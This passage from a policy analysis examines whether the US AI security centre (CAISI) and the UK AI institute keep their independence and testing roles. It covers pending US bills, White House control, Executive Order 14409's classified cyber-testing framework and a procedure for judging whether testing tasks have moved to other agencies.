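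Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Hindustan Times reports that Democrats will then take control. H.R. 9363 could still advance under Democratic control if its sponsors reintroduce it, because the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

#### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would change

H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish the centre inside NIST by law. It would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, so the initials would again be CAISI. The table uses the bill's text of 16 June, which the committee later amended.

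| Decision | Without a statute | Under the text of 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Close the centre | The administration can do it alone | Congress would have to repeal the law or let it expire after five years |
| Dismiss the director | The White House can do it, as it did with Burns | No change: no fixed term and no limit on dismissal |
| Publish an evaluation | Officials can stop it | The director may publish but need not |
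| Leave the centre out of White House talks on AI | Officials can do it | The director must have a place |
| Make a developer hand over a model | The centre has no such power | No change |

The director's place in White House talks could matter most. Under the bill, the director would take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convened, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre was apparently absent from the White House's first discussions of Mythos. The bill would have made that unlawful if the discussions counted as a formal interagency process, though a few advisers talking to the President probably wouldn't count.

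The bill would do less to protect publication. A director who could lose the job for publishing an unwelcome report would still have a strong reason to withhold it. The centre would also need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had supplied, and that information would be exempt from freedom of information requests. If the consent requirement were read broadly, a company could block most of a report on its own closed model.

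The committee added work on standards for AI agents, making models' reasoning easier to explain, and tracking AI systems that do AI research. But Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed. The June text allows 15 expert appointments at special rates of pay, up to the Vice President's salary. These appointments would be a real help to a centre of fewer than 50 people, though it would also have more to do. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre continue much as before, working a little better and producing a little more.

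#### The Great American AI Act and other proposals

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June, would also have written the centre into law, but with a larger role. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on their models' risks, and the centre would certify the private organisations that audited them. Transformer reports that one section would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

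This would bring the centre closer to being a regulator. It could also reduce the centre's own testing if the same small staff had to vet auditors, so a broader legal mandate wouldn't necessarily increase its capacity. The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills, one of which, the FRONTIER Act, includes the audit requirement. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on that bill.

A statute could also narrow the centre's work. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported writing the centre into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards. Such a law could keep the centre open without protecting its model testing. The assessor should read the list of duties in any new law before treating its passage as good news.

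It is unclear whether anyone in Britain has proposed a bill to establish the institute in law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's point about legislation concerned the power to demand models from developers, not protection from ministers, and an Act could provide either without the other. A British Act would probably be easier to undo than an American law, since a government with a Commons majority can usually repeal an Act it dislikes.

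### Who can direct or silence it

The US centre has no legal guarantee of independence, and White House officials seem to have helped run it since the spring, although the Associated Press story on ABC News describes it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". A senior Commerce official told The Information, a technology news site, that Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, in April to co-manage the centre, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA.

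That dates the invitation to about April, when the White House removed Burns. So Cairncross was probably already one of the centre's managers in June, when he and other officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. The White House therefore seems to have controlled the centre before the news of this came out in October.

The October plan would make this control more direct. Three unnamed senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

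On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, while The Information's were people still in government. The sources are therefore probably different, which makes the basic claim more credible. But neither account cites a document, and the Associated Press doesn't report whether the three officials had moved.

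#### Interference or influence

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The findings can cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a softened report could leave other agencies unprepared. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work.

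Others argue that closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in 2026 give this view some support. White House officials shaped the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 while the centre had only a marginal role in either, so its formal distance from the White House didn't give its results much weight. Having three of its leaders in the same building as Kratsios might at least mean that officials read its test results before making a decision.

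Both sides could be right, because closeness to the White House can help a result reach the President's advisers and also help those advisers change it. So far, the evidence of interference is stronger than the evidence of benefit. White House officials have reportedly stopped the centre's public reports, while the promised influence and money are still only hoped for. On that evidence, the US entry for control should be "reduced", because another body has held back findings. A rating of "lost" would go too far, because there is no sign that White House officials write the centre's conclusions.

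The new arrangement is also fragile, because an informal reporting line may end when the officials involved leave. Cairncross lost his job within weeks after the plan became public, and Hindustan Times reports that replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff.

#### Britain's links to the centre of government

The UK institute is not independent of government, and it is at least as close to its head of government as the US institute is. It began inside a ministry and is now part of the Prime Minister's department. Its senior staff have included two Prime Ministers' advisers and an official from GCHQ.

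The British institute nevertheless published embarrassing results about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during 2026. Closeness alone doesn't stop an institute from publishing such results, and the British case is fairly good evidence that it can bring influence. But those results did British ministers little harm, because the companies were American. A harder test would be publishing a result that embarrassed a company whose investment ministers were seeking, or that criticised the government's own use of AI. "Kept" is a reasonable entry for British control, though outsiders would probably not see a finding that ministers had suppressed.

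An assessor can look for such interference by following one report from the end of testing to publication and checking who chose the model, who approved the text, and what changed between drafts. The US centre took nine days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2. If a similar report later took three months, that would suggest an obstacle, and the assessor could compare the drafts to see whether officials had removed a conclusion or only a dangerous detail.

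### What Executive Order 14409 gave to other agencies

A government can also keep an institute intact but give its work to someone else. The main American example is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a new system for examining frontier models. They must consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary, but the order does not mention the centre.

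The agencies were to develop a classified process for testing how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and Pentagon officials. NIST has no listed role in that decision.

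The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for "up to 30 days" before release to other trusted partners, such as banks or power grid operators. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 15 September. Government access could begin as early as 2 August, 44 days before public release, but it could also begin on 31 August, because 30 days is a maximum. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "a window of 30 days", which could suggest that testers always get the full period.

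The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a large developer declines to take part or if the review is too short to find a problem. It also notes that the order provides no new money and doesn't settle which organisations will do the technical work, so the centre's staff could still run some of the tests even though the NSA decides what the results mean.

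#### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and the White House announced two days later that it was complete. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it. According to CNA, the centre has a role in the framework, and Transformer had reported in July that this role would be "crucial". Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the centre designs the tests, runs them, or only comments on other people's results.

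The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish them, and that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the government's assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Their reviews would add an outside check on the NSA's decisions, but would also move another part of model evaluation away from the US centre.

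### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

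The Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027. Trump's post didn't set a deadline or specify the Force's authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

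This remit doesn't include testing models, so the Force hasn't taken over the centre's evaluations, though its February report could recommend that someone else do so. In November the Justice Department announced a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. It works against criminals and foreign governments that misuse or compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so it doesn't count as a model tester either.

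### Deciding whether a task has moved

A country's testing capacity needs to be judged separately from its institute's. If all ten of an institute's cyber testers move to an intelligence agency with their software, the country can still test as many models for cyber risks as before, but the institute can no longer test any.

The following procedure gives both:

1. Define the task narrowly, by the models, the risk, the level of secrecy and the people who receive the result.
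2. Find dated evidence that the institute did the task before the change.
3. Find out whether the institute has done it since.
4. Find out whether another body has actually done it, since an order to do something isn't evidence that anyone has.
5. Use the answers to choose an entry from the table, or write "unknown" if one is missing.
6. If the task has moved, check whether the new body does it as well and sends the results to people who can act.

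| | Another body does the task | No other body does it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute still does it | Duplicated | Kept |
| The institute has stopped | Moved | Dropped |

#### The procedure applied to US cyber testing

An assessor needs to divide "cyber testing" more finely than into classified and unclassified work. The centre's remit covers unclassified evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, whereas the order of June 2026 concerns classified tests. But the centre's agreements with developers also allow classified work, so the two areas overlap.

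| Part of cyber testing | US centre before the order | US centre since the order | Another US agency since the order | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | Tested | Tested in July 2026 | Unknown | Kept or duplicated |
| Closed American models | Tested | Apparently tested in June 2026 | Has instructions; activity unknown | Probably kept, perhaps duplicated |
| Public reports devoted to closed American models | Last one in December 2024 | None | None apparent | Dropped before the order |
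| Deciding which models are "covered" | Not its task | Unknown | The NSA's director has the authority | New task, given to the NSA |

Nothing in this table suggests that cyber testing had moved out of the centre by July 2026. The order mainly gave the NSA a powerful new decision to make.

The entries for the centre's testing may be out of date, because the centre seems to have published no evaluations after July. A member of Congress could ask how many models the centre and the NSA have each tested per month since June, and how many of the centre's staff are working on the NSA's process. If the centre's number has fallen to zero while the NSA's has risen, the testing has moved to the NSA. If both agencies are testing the same models, the duplication costs money but could help each agency catch the other's mistakes.

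Moving the US institute fully into the NSA might improve US cyber testing, since the agency has classified knowledge of real attacks that a civilian centre may lack. But developers, businesses and foreign partners would probably see fewer results. The NSA also gathers intelligence by hacking foreign computer systems, so it could have reasons to use a model's hacking skills itself and keep them secret.

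The order's benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities. If the centre's biologists switched to working on them, its biological testing could stop without any official deciding to end it. The order doesn't assign biological testing to any other agency, so the correct entry would then be "dropped", even if the centre's headcount and budget had not changed.

Britain will need the same kind of check. The UK institute already tests AI agents for unauthorised actions, and the new National Agentic Security Unit will investigate incidents involving such agents. Investigating an incident is a different task from testing a model in advance, so the new unit will reduce the institute's capacity only if the institute's tests stop or its testers leave to join the unit.
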